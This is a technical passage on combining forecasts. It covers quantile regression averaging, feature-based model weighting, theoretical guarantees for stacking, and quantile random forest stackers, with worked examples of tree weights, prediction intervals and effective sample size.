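When both models forecast 20, the 90% and 95% quantiles are 21.0 and 21.4, in the right order. When the first model forecasts 19 and the second 21, the quantiles are 21.0 and 20.8. This is impossible, because demand can't have a 90% chance of staying below 21.0 and a 95% chance of staying below a lower number.

The usual repair is to sort the values, so that 20.8 becomes the 0.90 quantile and 21.0 the 0.95 quantile. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting never increases the total pinball loss across the quantiles, whatever the outcome. If demand is 20.5, for instance, the total falls from 0.065 to 0.055. However, sorting doesn't make badly estimated coefficients reliable.

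QRA's intervals also tend to be too narrow, and the method can perform poorly with more than a few base forecasters, according to *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023). Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite a test on Nordic electricity prices in which QRA's 90% intervals covered only 80.9% of outcomes. One remedy is to require convex weights at each quantile. Another is to average the point forecasts first and use that average as the only predictor. One variant in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) does this, which reduces the number of coefficients per quantile from seventeen to two.

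A linear formula also limits how the interval can respond to disagreement between the models. The interval's width is the difference between two linear functions of the forecasts, so it is linear too. If the interval widens when the first model's forecast rises relative to the second's, it must narrow when the first model's forecast falls. It can't widen in both cases unless the researcher adds the size of the disagreement as a predictor.

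Even so, QRA can work well when the base forecasters have different strengths. Agrawal and O'Sullivan used it to combine a neural network, a quantile random forest and a standard linear benchmark over a full year of British prices. Here the forest was a base forecaster, and the stacker was linear. QRA's continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, was 21.2% lower than the benchmark's. When prices rose above £200 per megawatt-hour, QRA's 90% intervals covered 65% of outcomes, compared with 6% for the benchmark, 12% for the neural network and 71% for the forest alone. These coverage figures come from few cases, since prices were that high for only 30 hours in 2024 and 52 in 2025.

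### Weights that depend on features of the series

A retailer with thousands of products may find that one method works best for seasonal products and another for products with a steady trend. *Feature-based forecast model averaging* (FFORMA), from Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, learns such patterns across many series. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, describe how it works. For each series in a large collection, FFORMA holds back the final stretch, fits nine forecasting methods to the rest and records each method's error on the final stretch. It also computes about forty features, such as the strength of the seasonal pattern. A series of small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it, then learns to turn the features into a score p for each method. The weight on method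 m is

wₘ = exp(pₘ) / [exp(p₁) + … + exp(p₉)]

These weights are positive and sum to one, so the combination is convex for every series. FFORMA can weight the methods differently for each series, but it can't correct an error that all nine methods share.

Cawood and van Zyl describe the training objective as the weighted average of the methods' own errors, w₁L₁ + … + w₉L₉. Training raises the score of any method whose error is below that average. But the objective doesn't account for errors that cancel when forecasts are combined. If two methods have expected errors of 1.0 and 1.1 on a certain kind of series, the objective is lowest with all the weight on the first, even if their errors usually have opposite signs.

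FFORMA came second in the M4 forecasting competition, which had 100,000 series. Cawood and van Zyl later compared it with a much less constrained stacker, a neural network that predicts the outcome directly from the base forecasts and features of the series. They also tested a random forest that uses the features to pick one method for each series. This forest is a selector, so its results don't show how a quantile random forest would perform as a stacker. All four approaches in the table use the same five base forecasters. A score of 1 matches a naive benchmark, and lower is better.

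| M4 series | Simple average | FFORMA | Neural stacker | Forest selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly (414 series) | 0.847 | 0.415 | 1.427 | 0.423 |
| Daily (4,227) | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.981 |
| Weekly (359) | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Monthly (48,000) | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Quarterly (24,000) | 0.856 | 0.816 | 0.838 | 0.830 |
| Yearly (23,000) | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.771 | 0.752 |

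The neural stacker had the best result on the daily series and by far the worst on the hourly series. Cawood and van Zyl attribute the poor hourly result partly to the small number of series and the long 48-step horizon. The base forecasters were about equally accurate on the daily series, so FFORMA could gain little by choosing between them.

Leakage may have helped the learned methods somewhat. Cawood and van Zyl reused forecasts submitted to the competition and split the series at random into training and validation groups. The learned methods therefore seem to have been trained on the competition outcomes of other series, which no entrant had when forecasting.

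### Free nonlinear functions

The neural stacker belongs to the most flexible group, in which the combined forecast can be any function of the base forecasts. It can learn, for example, that model A is reliable unless its forecast exceeds model B's by more than a gigawatt, in which case demand is usually close to B's forecast. Unlike FFORMA, it can also correct errors that all the base forecasts share, and the correction can vary with the level of demand.

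A free stacker need not return 100 when every base forecast is 100. Its forecast is based on outcomes in past cases with similar forecasts, so if those outcomes averaged 97, it may forecast 97. This is an improvement if the base forecasts really are too high at this level. But suppose there were only nine such cases, independent of one another, and the outcomes had a standard deviation of 6. Their average then has a standard error of 6/√9 = 2, so a shortfall of 3 could easily be chance. A convex combination would return 100 whether or not the shortfall is real.

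The early evidence for nonlinear combinations is weak. Wang and colleagues report that neural-network combinations generally beat linear ones in the studies they reviewed, but these studies used fewer than ten series, and the researchers may have picked series that gave that result.

### What the theory guarantees

The operator could also train several types of stacker and let held-out data choose between them. Hasson, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Learning Ensembling Strategies with Applications to Time Series Forecasting*, prove that this choice can't go far wrong under certain conditions. The procedure uses one set of cases to train the base models and the stackers, and a separate validation set to pick the stacker with the lowest loss. In simplified form, the result is

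expected loss of the chosen stacker ≤ (1 + 2δ) × expected loss of the best stacker in the family + error term

where δ is any positive number. A smaller δ tightens the first part but makes the error term larger. The error term shrinks as the validation set grows. For a finite family it increases only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 less than triples it. Earlier theory dealt with fixed combinations, while this result also covers stackers that learn from data.

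The theorem assumes that all cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Hourly demand violates this assumption, and Hasson and colleagues say the theorem doesn't apply directly to time series. It also guarantees only that the chosen stacker will be nearly as good as the best candidate, which may itself be poor. The theorem holds even when the stackers train on in-sample forecasts, because all the candidates then have the same flaw. With a short validation set, the error term can be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

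In their experiments, Hasson and colleagues used weighted averages whose weights could vary across series, time steps and quantiles. They used validation data to choose how much variation to allow. The table gives the average loss over the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles for six base forecasters, or five on the Wikipedia data.

| Data | Mean | Median | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.0616 | 0.0549 | 0.0494 |
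| Kaggle | 0.1556 | 0.1323 | 0.1663 |
| M4 daily | 0.0431 | 0.0351 | 0.0266 |
| Traffic | 0.1458 | 0.1230 | 0.0940 |
| Wikipedia | 0.3866 | 0.3489 | 0.3187 |

The learned weights had a loss 9–24% lower than the median's on four datasets, but 26% higher on the Kaggle data. The final weights came from a single stretch of data as long as the forecast horizon, so they could easily reflect conditions that didn't last.

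The guarantee wouldn't have ruled out the Kaggle result even with independent data. The family could make weights more alike across series, time steps and quantiles, but it had no way to pull different forecasters' weights towards equality. An operator can guard against doing much worse than the simple average by including it among the candidates. Each additional candidate adds only one to the number inside the theorem's logarithm.

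## How a quantile random forest combines forecasts

A quantile random forest is an unconstrained, nonlinear stacking model made of hundreds of *regression trees*. The trees find past cases in which the base forecasts were similar to today's, and the forest uses the outcomes of those cases to make its forecast.

### How the trees grow

A regression tree divides past cases into groups through a series of cuts. In stacking, each case is a set of base forecasts with the outcome that followed, and each cut is on one forecaster's forecast. For example, a cut on model A at 20 gigawatts separates the hours when A forecast less than 20 from those when it forecast more. Further cuts divide these groups, and the final groups are the tree's *leaves*. The tree's point forecast for a new hour is the mean outcome of the past hours in the leaf that the new hour falls into.

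A single tree is unstable, because a small change in the data can move an early cut and with it every cut below. A *random forest* averages many trees that differ from one another by chance. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, describe the standard algorithm, which Leo Breiman published in 2001:

1. From the n past cases, draw n at random with replacement. This *bootstrap sample* contains some cases more than once and omits others.
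2. Choose a few base forecasters at random.
3. Among all possible cuts on those forecasters, make the one that most reduces the variance of the outcomes within groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each new group until the groups are too small to divide.
5. Return to step 1 for the next tree.

The reduction in step 3 is the variance of the outcomes before the cut minus the average variance in the two parts after it, with each part weighted by its number of cases.

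A bootstrap sample from a record of n cases omits any given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% unless n is very small. *Randomization as Regularization* (2019) explains that these omissions stop the forest from simply reproducing its training data. A tree with one case per leaf returns the exact outcome of every case it was trained on, but trees that omit a case return another case's outcome instead.

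Many analysts choose a forest's settings by testing its trees on the cases they omitted. For hourly demand, the rolling procedure is safer, because testing on omitted cases leaks information just as a random split does. A tree that omits 6 p.m. has probably trained on 5 p.m. or 7 p.m. of the same day.

### Weights on past outcomes

An ordinary random forest needs only the mean outcome of each leaf. Meinshausen kept all the outcomes in each leaf, which turns the forest into a method for estimating a whole distribution. Let x be the new set of base forecasts. In a single tree, past case i has the weight

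wᵢ(x, tree) = 1 / (number of past cases in the leaf of x), if case i is in that leaf

wᵢ(x, tree) = 0, if it is not

and its weight in the forest, wᵢ(x), is the average of these weights over all trees. The weights are never negative and sum to one. If yᵢ is the outcome of case i, then

point forecast = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

estimated F(y|x) = total weight of the past cases with outcomes at or below y

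The quantile at level τ is the smallest past outcome at which this total reaches τ.

The simple average is also a weighted sum, f₁/M + … + f_M/M, but it gives its weights to the forecasters, while a forest gives them to past outcomes. Today's base forecasts determine which past outcomes get weight but don't enter the sum. Because no forecaster has a weight in the forest, an operator can't read off that model A counts for 30% of tomorrow's forecast.

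This example uses a record of eight days and two forecasters, A and B. Tree 1 splits on forecast A at 95 and 108, and tree 2 splits on forecast B at 103 and 112. To keep the arithmetic short, the example fixes these splits in advance and uses all eight days in both trees, without a bootstrap. On the new day, A forecasts 104 and B forecasts 108.

| Day | A | B | Outcome | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Weight in the forest |
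|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 90 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 98 | 102 | 104 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 102 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 101 | 107 | 108 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/24 |
| 6 | 106 | 104 | 107 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 7/24 |
| 7 | 110 | 114 | 116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 112 | 110 | 115 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

In tree 1, the new day falls between the two cuts, along with days 3 to 6, so each of those four days gets a weight of 1/4. In tree 2, the new day shares a leaf with days 5, 6 and 8, which get 1/3 each. Days 5 and 6 share a leaf with the new day in both trees, so they get the largest average weights, (1/4 + 1/3)/2 = 7/24 each.

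The weighted mean of the outcomes is 107.6, compared with a simple average of 106. For the quantiles, the outcomes with positive weight go in order:

| Outcome | Weight | Total weight so far |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 104 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 107 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 108 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 115 | 0.17 | 1 |

The total first reaches 0.5 at 107, which is the median. It passes 0.1 at 102 and 0.9 at 115, so the 10% and 90% quantiles are the lowest and highest of the five outcomes. Five outcomes are too few for a reliable interval.

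*Censored Quantile Regression Forest* (2020) notes that these quantiles also minimize the pinball loss when each past outcome counts in proportion to its weight. The forest's weights change with every new set of forecasts, unlike QRA's coefficients, which are the same in all conditions. The forest's quantiles also can't cross, because they all come from one list of weighted outcomes, and the running total of the weights never falls as the outcomes increase.

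### Correcting a shared bias

On all eight days the outcome was 2 to 4 above the simple average of A and B. Convex weights can't correct a bias that both forecasters share. The forest can correct it without a separate bias term because its forecast consists of observed outcomes, which already include whatever the forecasters missed.

The forest in the example only partly corrects the simple average's bias. Past outcomes exceeded the simple average by 3.4 on average, so adding this shortfall to today's 106 would give 109.4, compared with the forest's 107.6. The forest's forecast is lower because its two trees have wide leaves. On the days that got weight, the average of A and B had a weighted mean of 104.3, which is 1.7 below today's, and the outcomes were 3.3 higher than that mean. The forest's forecast therefore included nearly the whole bias, but added to 104.3 instead of 106. With a longer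 record, the leaves could be narrower, and this gap would shrink.

### The limit on range

Now suppose A forecasts 130 and B forecasts 134, far above anything in the record. Tree 1 puts the new day with days 7 and 8, and tree 2 puts it with day 7 alone. Day 7 gets a weight of 3/4 and day 8 gets 1/4, so the forest forecasts 0.75 × 116 + 0.25 × 115 = 115.75. The simple average is 132. If A had forecast 1,300, the forest would still forecast 115.75, because the highest leaf has no upper edge.

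*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) gives a short proof that every forest's point forecast lies between the lowest and highest past outcomes, because it is a convex combination of those outcomes. The forest's quantiles are themselves past outcomes, so the upper end of an interval can't exceed the highest past outcome either. A convex combination of forecasts is bounded by the individual forecasts for the same reason, but it rises when the forecasters raise their forecasts, while a forest's bounds stay fixed until someone adds new outcomes and retrains it.

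In the earlier heatwave example, every model forecast 25 gigawatts after a long spell near 20. A forest would still forecast about 20. If the models are right, that is much worse than the 24 from the regression with an intercept.

How often this matters depends on the data. If outcomes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the chance that the next one exceeds all n previous ones is 1/(n + 1). That is about 5% with 20 past cases and 0.02% with the operator's 4,416. With a trend, new records are much more common. Zhang and colleagues used a forest to forecast corn yields in the counties of Iowa, where better seeds and farming methods have raised yields for decades. For 2015, the forest's root mean squared error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of an ordinary linear regression. They attribute this to the upward trend and to years so hot and dry that the weather was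 outside the range of the training data. Their forest's predictors were weather and soil measurements, but a forest that stacked forecasts of the same yields would also be unable to predict above the highest yield in its training data, even if every base forecaster had the trend right.

In the simulations in *Progression* (2024), a standard forest trained on 1,000 cases predicted constants outside the range of those cases. When test cases went well beyond that range, it did worse than the three other methods in every scenario. A local linear forest did better because it fits a straight line to the weighted cases instead of taking their mean, so it can continue a slope.

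Another remedy is to fit the trend with a regression. Zhang and colleagues first fit a linear regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero, then train a forest on the regression's errors and add the two forecasts. In all their simulations, this method had lower errors than a plain forest, and the difference was much larger when the test cases were outside the training range. The method assumes that the linear pattern will continue, which past data can't confirm. In stacking, the simple average of the forecasts can replace the regression, so that the forest learns only how outcomes depart from that average.

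### Leaf size, number of trees and forecasters per cut

A forest has few settings, and the defaults usually work reasonably well, according to *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (Probst, Wright and Boulesteix, 2018). The table compares the defaults for regression in the R package *randomForest* with the settings in Meinshausen's tests and in *Stacking for Probabilistic Short-term Load Forecasting*, which used sixteen base forecasts as predictors.

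| Setting | randomForest default | Meinshausen | Dudek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of predictors tried at each cut | One third | One third | One third |
| Minimum group size | 5 | More than 10 | 10, the best of nine values from 1 to 60 |

The group sizes aren't fully comparable. *randomForest* stops dividing a group once it is smaller than the chosen size, so it can still split a group of ten into nine cases and one. Other programs set a minimum size for the leaves themselves, which rules out that split.

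Leaf size determines how similar a past case must be to the current one to receive weight. If every leaf held the whole record, each of the n past outcomes would have a weight of 1/n and the base forecasts would have no effect. If every leaf held one case, each tree would return a single past outcome. Smaller leaves contain closer matches but give noisier averages. The best size also depends on the length of the record. With 30 past cases and at least ten per leaf, a tree can have no more than three leaves.

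A forest's point forecast is a simple average of its trees' forecasts, so the earlier formula for averaging forecasters also gives the benefit of adding trees. If the errors of any two trees have a correlation of 0.5, a forest of 100 trees has 50.5% of a single tree's error variance, and a forest of 1,000 has 50.05%. This agrees with the experiments that Probst and colleagues review, where the first 100 trees often brought the biggest gain. They also cite a proof that more trees are always better for mean squared error, so the number of trees depends on computing time and doesn't need tuning. But adding trees doesn't remove the error they share from learning on the same record.

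Intervals may need more trees than point forecasts. Meinshausen and Heinze's *Package {quantregForest}* describes how Meinshausen's software stores one randomly chosen outcome for each leaf of each tree. Over many trees, these random choices reproduce the weights in the formula. But with 100 trees, the 0.05 quantile depends on the lowest five or so of 100 sampled outcomes, so growing the forest again could change it noticeably.

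Trying fewer forecasters at each cut lowers the correlation between trees, but each tree gets worse because the best forecaster is often unavailable. Probst and colleagues recommend trying a small number when many predictors are relevant and a large number when only a few are. Nearly all base forecasts are relevant, since each is an attempt to predict the outcome, and this suggests trying a small number. In one set of experiments they review, trying the square root of the number of predictors worked better than trying a third of them in regressions with few predictors. For sixteen forecasters, that would mean trying four at each cut instead of five or six.

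Drawing fewer cases for each tree has a similar effect. In another cited study, it gave better results on most datasets than drawing the standard n cases.

### What correlated forecasts do to the cuts

Base forecasters usually agree about whether demand will be high or low, so a cut on one splits the cases in nearly the same way as a cut on another. In the eight-day record, the best first cut on A is at 100.5 and the best first cut on B is at 103. Both cuts separate days 1 to 4 from days 5 to 8 and reduce the variance of the outcomes from 58.1 to 17.5, so they tie if both forecasters are candidates.

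Such ties don't harm the point forecast, since either cut leads to the same outcomes. But they make it hard to tell which forecasters the forest relies on, because the one with the most cuts may have been only slightly better at separating the cases. A slightly better forecaster can also keep the rest from being used if every forecaster is a candidate at every cut. Probst and colleagues describe this as strong variables masking weaker ones that could help with a small group of cases. Choosing the candidates at random gives the weaker ones a chance to be used.

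Near-copies reduce that chance. If ten of the sixteen models are versions of one program, a random draw of five contains about three of them on average, and most trees will make much the same splits. Near-copies harm the forest less directly than they harm a simple average, where the ten versions have 10/16 of the weight, but removing duplicates should help here too.

A bigger difficulty is that the useful information may be in the differences between forecasts. Suppose demand is close to model B's forecast whenever A exceeds B by more than a gigawatt. On a chart of A against B, this region has a diagonal boundary, but each cut in a tree is horizontal or vertical. The tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and each step needs enough past cases. Large differences between highly correlated forecasts are rare, so there may be too few cases. With A − B as an extra predictor, the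 tree could represent the boundary with one cut.

The example shows what can happen without such cases. If A forecasts 112 and B forecasts 92, tree 1 groups the new day with days 7 and 8, when both forecasts were high, and tree 2 groups it with days 1 to 4, when both were fairly low. The forest forecasts 107.1, halfway between the means of the two groups, though neither group resembles the new day. The simple average is 102. Past data give little support for either forecast, but the forest's looks better supported because it is calculated from past outcomes.

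### Keeping only the largest weights

A forest trained on thousands of past cases may put a small weight on hundreds of them. Koster and Krüger (2025), in *Simplifying Random Forests’ Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested keeping only the k largest weights and rescaling them to sum to one. In one example, they forecast the salary of a 47-year-old man in the German financial sector. The full forest put weight on 171 past observations and forecast 84,705 euros. The five largest weights made up 47% of the total and gave 84,184 euros. Three of those five observations were the same man in earlier years.

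The main test covered 18 datasets on subjects such as house prices, wine quality and taxi fares. None involved combining forecasts. The table gives the median error across the datasets relative to the full forest, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The continuous ranked probability score measures error across the whole distribution.

| Number of weights kept | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
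| Whole distribution | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Squared error of the mean | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Using only twenty past cases worked about as well as using all of them, and using fifty worked slightly better. On most datasets, the fifty largest weights made up more than half of the total weight, even though every training set had over 4,500 cases.

Koster and Krüger use a simplified model with a few important weights and many unimportant ones to explain how discarding information can help. If the forest estimates the large weights precisely and the small ones badly, setting the small ones to zero can remove more noise than information, even if they are right on average. If the small weights are precise, removing them makes the forecast worse. The method also helps little when the predictors are uninformative, because the best forecast then gives every observation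 in the record equal weight.

The eight-day example shows why dropping the smaller weights distorts a distribution more than its mean. Keeping only the two largest weights gives days 5 and 6 a weight of 1/2 each. The mean barely changes, from 107.6 to 107.5, but the range from the 10% to the 90% quantile shrinks from 102–115 to 107–108.

The best settings also depend on k. With three weights, the median score for the whole distribution was 1.31 times the full forest's when Koster and Krüger tuned the settings for the full forest, and 1.20 times when they tuned them for three weights.

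The method's main attraction for the operator is that it can explain a forecast by listing the twenty past hours used to make it. The results provide little evidence about short records, where twenty cases may be most of the data.

### Cutting for quantiles directly

Meinshausen's forest estimates quantiles, but it cuts the data to separate means. Suppose the outcomes are 99, 99, 101 and 101 on one side of a possible cut, and 90, 90, 110 and 110 on the other. Both sides have a mean of 100, so the cut has no value under the standard rule, although a 90% interval should be far wider on the second side.

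Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, replace the rule with one that responds to quantiles. For a single quantile, the algorithm

1. computes that quantile for the group it is about to divide,
2. labels each case by whether its outcome is above or below it,
3. makes the cut that best separates the two labels.

In the small example, the 0.75 quantile of all eight outcomes is 101. Both outcomes above it are on the second side, so the cut counts as an improvement under the new rule. To estimate several quantiles with one forest, the algorithm labels each case by the interval between quantiles that contains its outcome.

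Athey and colleagues compared the two kinds of forest on 2,000 simulated cases with 40 predictors, only the first of which affected the outcome. When that predictor shifted the mean, both forests detected the change. When it left the mean at zero and doubled the standard deviation from 1 to 2, the true 0.9 quantile rose from 1.28 to 2.56. The generalized forest detected this change, but Meinshausen's method, in their words, "breaks down completely". They add that their forest isn't always better.

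The simulation is an extreme case, because spread and mean often change together. If high demand is harder to forecast, cuts that separate high from low demand also separate wide distributions from narrow ones. A stacker would gain more from the new rule when one base forecast indicates how uncertain the outcome is but not whether it will be higher or lower.

Generalized forests are also *honest*, which means that each tree uses half of its cases to choose the cuts and the other half to fill the leaves. An unusual outcome then can't both create a leaf and determine its contents. But each step uses only half of the tree's cases, which could make forecasts less accurate when the record is short. *Time series quantile regression using random forests* (2022) adapts the generalized forest to time series by using a series' own past values as predictors.

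### Guarantees for long records

Under certain conditions, the distribution a forest estimates approaches the true one as the record grows. Meinshausen's proof requires the number of cases in every leaf to grow without limit while their share of the record shrinks to zero. Each leaf then holds closer and closer matches to the case being forecast, and still has enough of them to average out chance variation in the outcomes. Hasson, Wang and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2021) that this proof covers only forests whose weights don't depend on the outcomes, whereas the standard rule uses the outcomes to choose every cut. They give the first proof for quantile random forests that use the standard rule.

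Their proof also needs strong assumptions. The outcome must have a normal distribution with a fixed variance, which excludes the changes in variance that make a forest attractive for intervals. The predictors must be spread evenly over all possible combinations of values, including those where one is very high and another very low, and sixteen forecasts of the same demand are not spread this way. Like Meinshausen's proof, theirs requires independent cases, but neighboring hours are not independent.

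## Prediction intervals from a forest stacker

Those proofs leave open how well a forest's intervals will perform in practice, which depends largely on the predictors the forest receives and the number of past outcomes that share the weight.

### From point forecasts to intervals

As with quantile regression averaging (QRA), the base forecasters need to supply only point forecasts. The forest sets the width of the interval using the outcomes in past hours with similar forecasts. Hydrologists call a similar approach *post-processing*. Papacharalampous and Tyralis (2022), in *A review of machine learning concepts and methods for addressing challenges*, define it as using the single-value outputs of river-flow models as predictors in a regression that produces probabilistic forecasts.

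A single forest can produce every quantile, because the operator reads them all from the same running total of weights. Meinshausen considered growing a separate forest for each quantile and thought it might be slightly more accurate, but it would take more computing and the quantiles could then cross. In his tests on five datasets, 95% intervals from a single forest covered between 90.2% and 98.6% of outcomes. The lowest figure came from a dataset with only 51 cases, where the measured coverage of even perfect intervals would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

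### Widening the interval when forecasters disagree

A forest can learn to widen its interval when the forecasters disagree, if past disagreement coincided with larger errors. Suppose the average forecast was near 20 gigawatts in 200 past hours. In half of those hours the sixteen forecasts were close together, and the middle 90% of outcomes ran from 19.5 to 20.5. In the other half the forecasts were far apart, and the middle 90% ran from 18.8 to 21.2. A forest that separates the two groups gives an interval 1.0 gigawatt wide when the forecasts agree and 2.4 wide when they don't. If the outcomes had been equally scattered in both groups, separating them would not have changed the width. The linear pool's interval widens with any disagreement, even if disagreement has never coincided with larger errors.

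Average demand is 20 in both groups, so separating them brings no improvement under the standard cutting rule. Generalized forests can detect the difference. A simpler remedy is to replace the sixteen forecasts with two predictors, their mean and their standard deviation, and pick one of the two at random for each cut. About half the cuts must then use the standard deviation. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) also picked one predictor at random for each cut in a forest with two predictors, though not these two. Its intervals for weather forecasts had close to the stated coverage on average. If the sixteen forecasts are kept as predictors too, the forest will rarely cut on the standard deviation, because the candidates for a cut will usually include forecasts that are much better at separating high demand from low.

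Some base forecasters also supply quantiles, which give the forest a measure of each forecaster's uncertainty. The table compares the three kinds of input for sixteen models.

| Input | Number of predictors | What can change the interval's width | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts | 16 | The scatter of outcomes after similar forecasts | The forest needs many cuts to detect disagreement |
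| Three quantiles from each model | 48 | The same, plus each model's own uncertainty | Many near-duplicate predictors, and an archive must hold past quantiles |
| Mean and standard deviation of the point forecasts | 2 | The level of the forecasts and their disagreement | The forest can't tell which model is high and which is low |

With a short record, the two-predictor version looks safest because a tree with three or four leaves can't use 48 predictors. But if one model is much better than the others, averaging the models first loses useful information.

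Agrawal and O'Sullivan's 21.2% improvement on British electricity prices is indirect evidence for using base quantiles. Their benchmark applied QRA to point forecasts from one linear model fitted to three windows of different lengths, while the better combination applied it to the quantiles of three different models. That combination also had better base models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using quantiles.

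### Effective sample size

A forest may give weight to hundreds of past outcomes and still rely mostly on a few. If the outcomes are independent and have variance σ², their weighted mean has variance

σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

while an equally weighted mean of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m is

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Twenty equal weights of 1/20 give an effective size of 20. In the eight-day example, five outcomes have positive weight, and the effective size is 1/0.229, or about 4.4.

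In the salary forecast from Koster and Krüger, the five largest of the 171 weights summed to 0.47, and their relative sizes are known. The effective sample size was about 20 if the other 0.53 was spread evenly over the remaining 166 observations, and about 13 if it was as concentrated as possible, with no weight larger than the fifth. Both figures are too high, because three of the top five observations were the same man in different years and the formula treats them as independent. The operator has the same problem with observations from 6 p.m. and 7 p.m. on the same day.

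Larger leaves raise the minimum effective size. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the largest weight, because the weights sum to one. If every leaf holds at least ten different cases, no weight exceeds 1/10, so the effective size is at least 10. In Meinshausen's proof, the smallest leaf grows without limit, so by the same step the sum of squared weights tends to zero and the effective size grows without limit.

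The forest also uses a weighted mean to estimate the probability that demand stays below a given level, counting outcomes below that level as one and outcomes above it as zero. With an effective sample size of 20 and a true probability of 95%, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 20), or about 5 percentage points, so the forest's "0.95 quantile" could easily be the true 0.90 quantile.

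### How many outcomes an interval needs

Suppose n past outcomes and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, and that there are no ties. The next outcome is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. It falls outside the range of the past outcomes only if it is the lowest or the highest of them all, which has probability 2/(n + 1). Therefore

coverage of the range from lowest to highest = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

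To reach 90% coverage on average, a prediction interval that stays within the range of the observed outcomes needs at least 19 of them. It needs at least 39 for 95% coverage and 199 for 99%.

A forest's 90% interval runs from its 0.05 to its 0.95 quantile and often excludes the most extreme values. When the weights are equal, the interval's coverage follows from the same ranking argument.

| Past outcomes with equal weight | Coverage of the whole range | Coverage of the "90%" interval |
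|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 20 | 90% | 86% |
| 50 | 96% | 88% |
| 100 | 98% | 89% |

With unequal weights, the effective size gives a rough estimate of the coverage. The 80% interval in the eight-day example ran from the lowest weighted outcome to the highest, and an effective size of 4.4 suggests coverage of (4.4 − 1)/(4.4 + 1), or roughly 60%.

These figures are averages over many possible records, and a particular record can give much lower coverage. For independent outcomes, the chance that the range of n outcomes covers less than a share c of the distribution is n·cⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)·cⁿ. With 19 outcomes, there is an 8% chance that the range covers less than 80%, even though average coverage is 90%.

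A forest's intervals can also be too wide. A leaf contains hours in which the forecasts were similar but not identical, so some of the scatter in its outcomes comes from differences in expected demand. Smaller leaves reduce this extra scatter but also reduce the effective size.

### In-sample and out-of-bag residuals

Instead of using the weighted outcomes directly, the operator can add the quantiles of the forest's past errors, or *residuals*, to its point forecast. This works only if the past errors are as large as the errors on new cases will be.

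In-sample residuals from a fully grown forest, with one case per leaf, fail this test badly. About 63% of the trees contain any given hour and return its exact demand, so

in-sample forecast = 0.63 × actual demand + 0.37 × mean forecast of the trees that omitted the hour

If demand in one hour was 21.0 gigawatts and the trees trained without that hour forecast 20.0 on average, the forest's in-sample forecast is 20.63. The residual is 0.37 gigawatts, although the trees that had not seen the outcome were off by 1.0. All the residuals shrink by about this factor, so the intervals are 37% as wide as they should be. With normally distributed errors, a "90%" interval would cover only about 45% of new outcomes.

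*Out-of-bag* residuals avoid this because they come from forecasting each past case with only the trees trained without it. Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Random Forest Prediction Intervals*, take the 90th percentile of the absolute out-of-bag errors and extend the interval that far on either side of the forest's forecast. This needs no second forest, and the interval can extend beyond the highest past outcome, which a quantile random forest's interval can't do.

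They compared these intervals with those of quantile random forests on 60 datasets of 96 to 45,730 cases. The datasets came from ordinary regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete, and didn't involve combining forecasts. The out-of-bag intervals had average coverage close to the intended 90%, while the quantile forest's coverage was well above or below 90% on many datasets. The out-of-bag intervals were also usually narrower than the quantile forest's or about as wide, probably because they pool the errors from the whole record, whereas a quantile forest estimates each distribution from a small number of similar cases.

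Pooling gives every interval the same width. In simulations where the size of the errors varied, the out-of-bag intervals covered too many outcomes where errors were small and too few where they were large. When Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues checked coverage at particular values of the predictors, quantile forests did better in most of these simulations. If disagreement between the base forecasters is a good sign of larger errors, the operator has a reason to prefer a quantile forest or the method in *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (Lu and Hardin, 2021). That method estimates a separate distribution of forecast errors for each new case. *RFpredInterval* (2021), which describes software for forest intervals, explains that the method then adds the quantiles of this distribution to the point forecast.

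Wang, Wu and Nettleton (2023) prove in *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals* that slightly widened out-of-bag intervals have nearly the stated coverage in finite samples. The proof requires independent cases and outcomes whose squares don't have a heavy tail, but the forest's forecasts don't need to approach the true mean. It relies on the forecast hardly changing when one case is removed. The intervals also need fewer cases than separate upper and lower quantiles do, because they ignore the sign of each error. A 90% interval requires at least 9 errors and a 95% interval at least 19. With fewer errors, the interval is infinitely wide.

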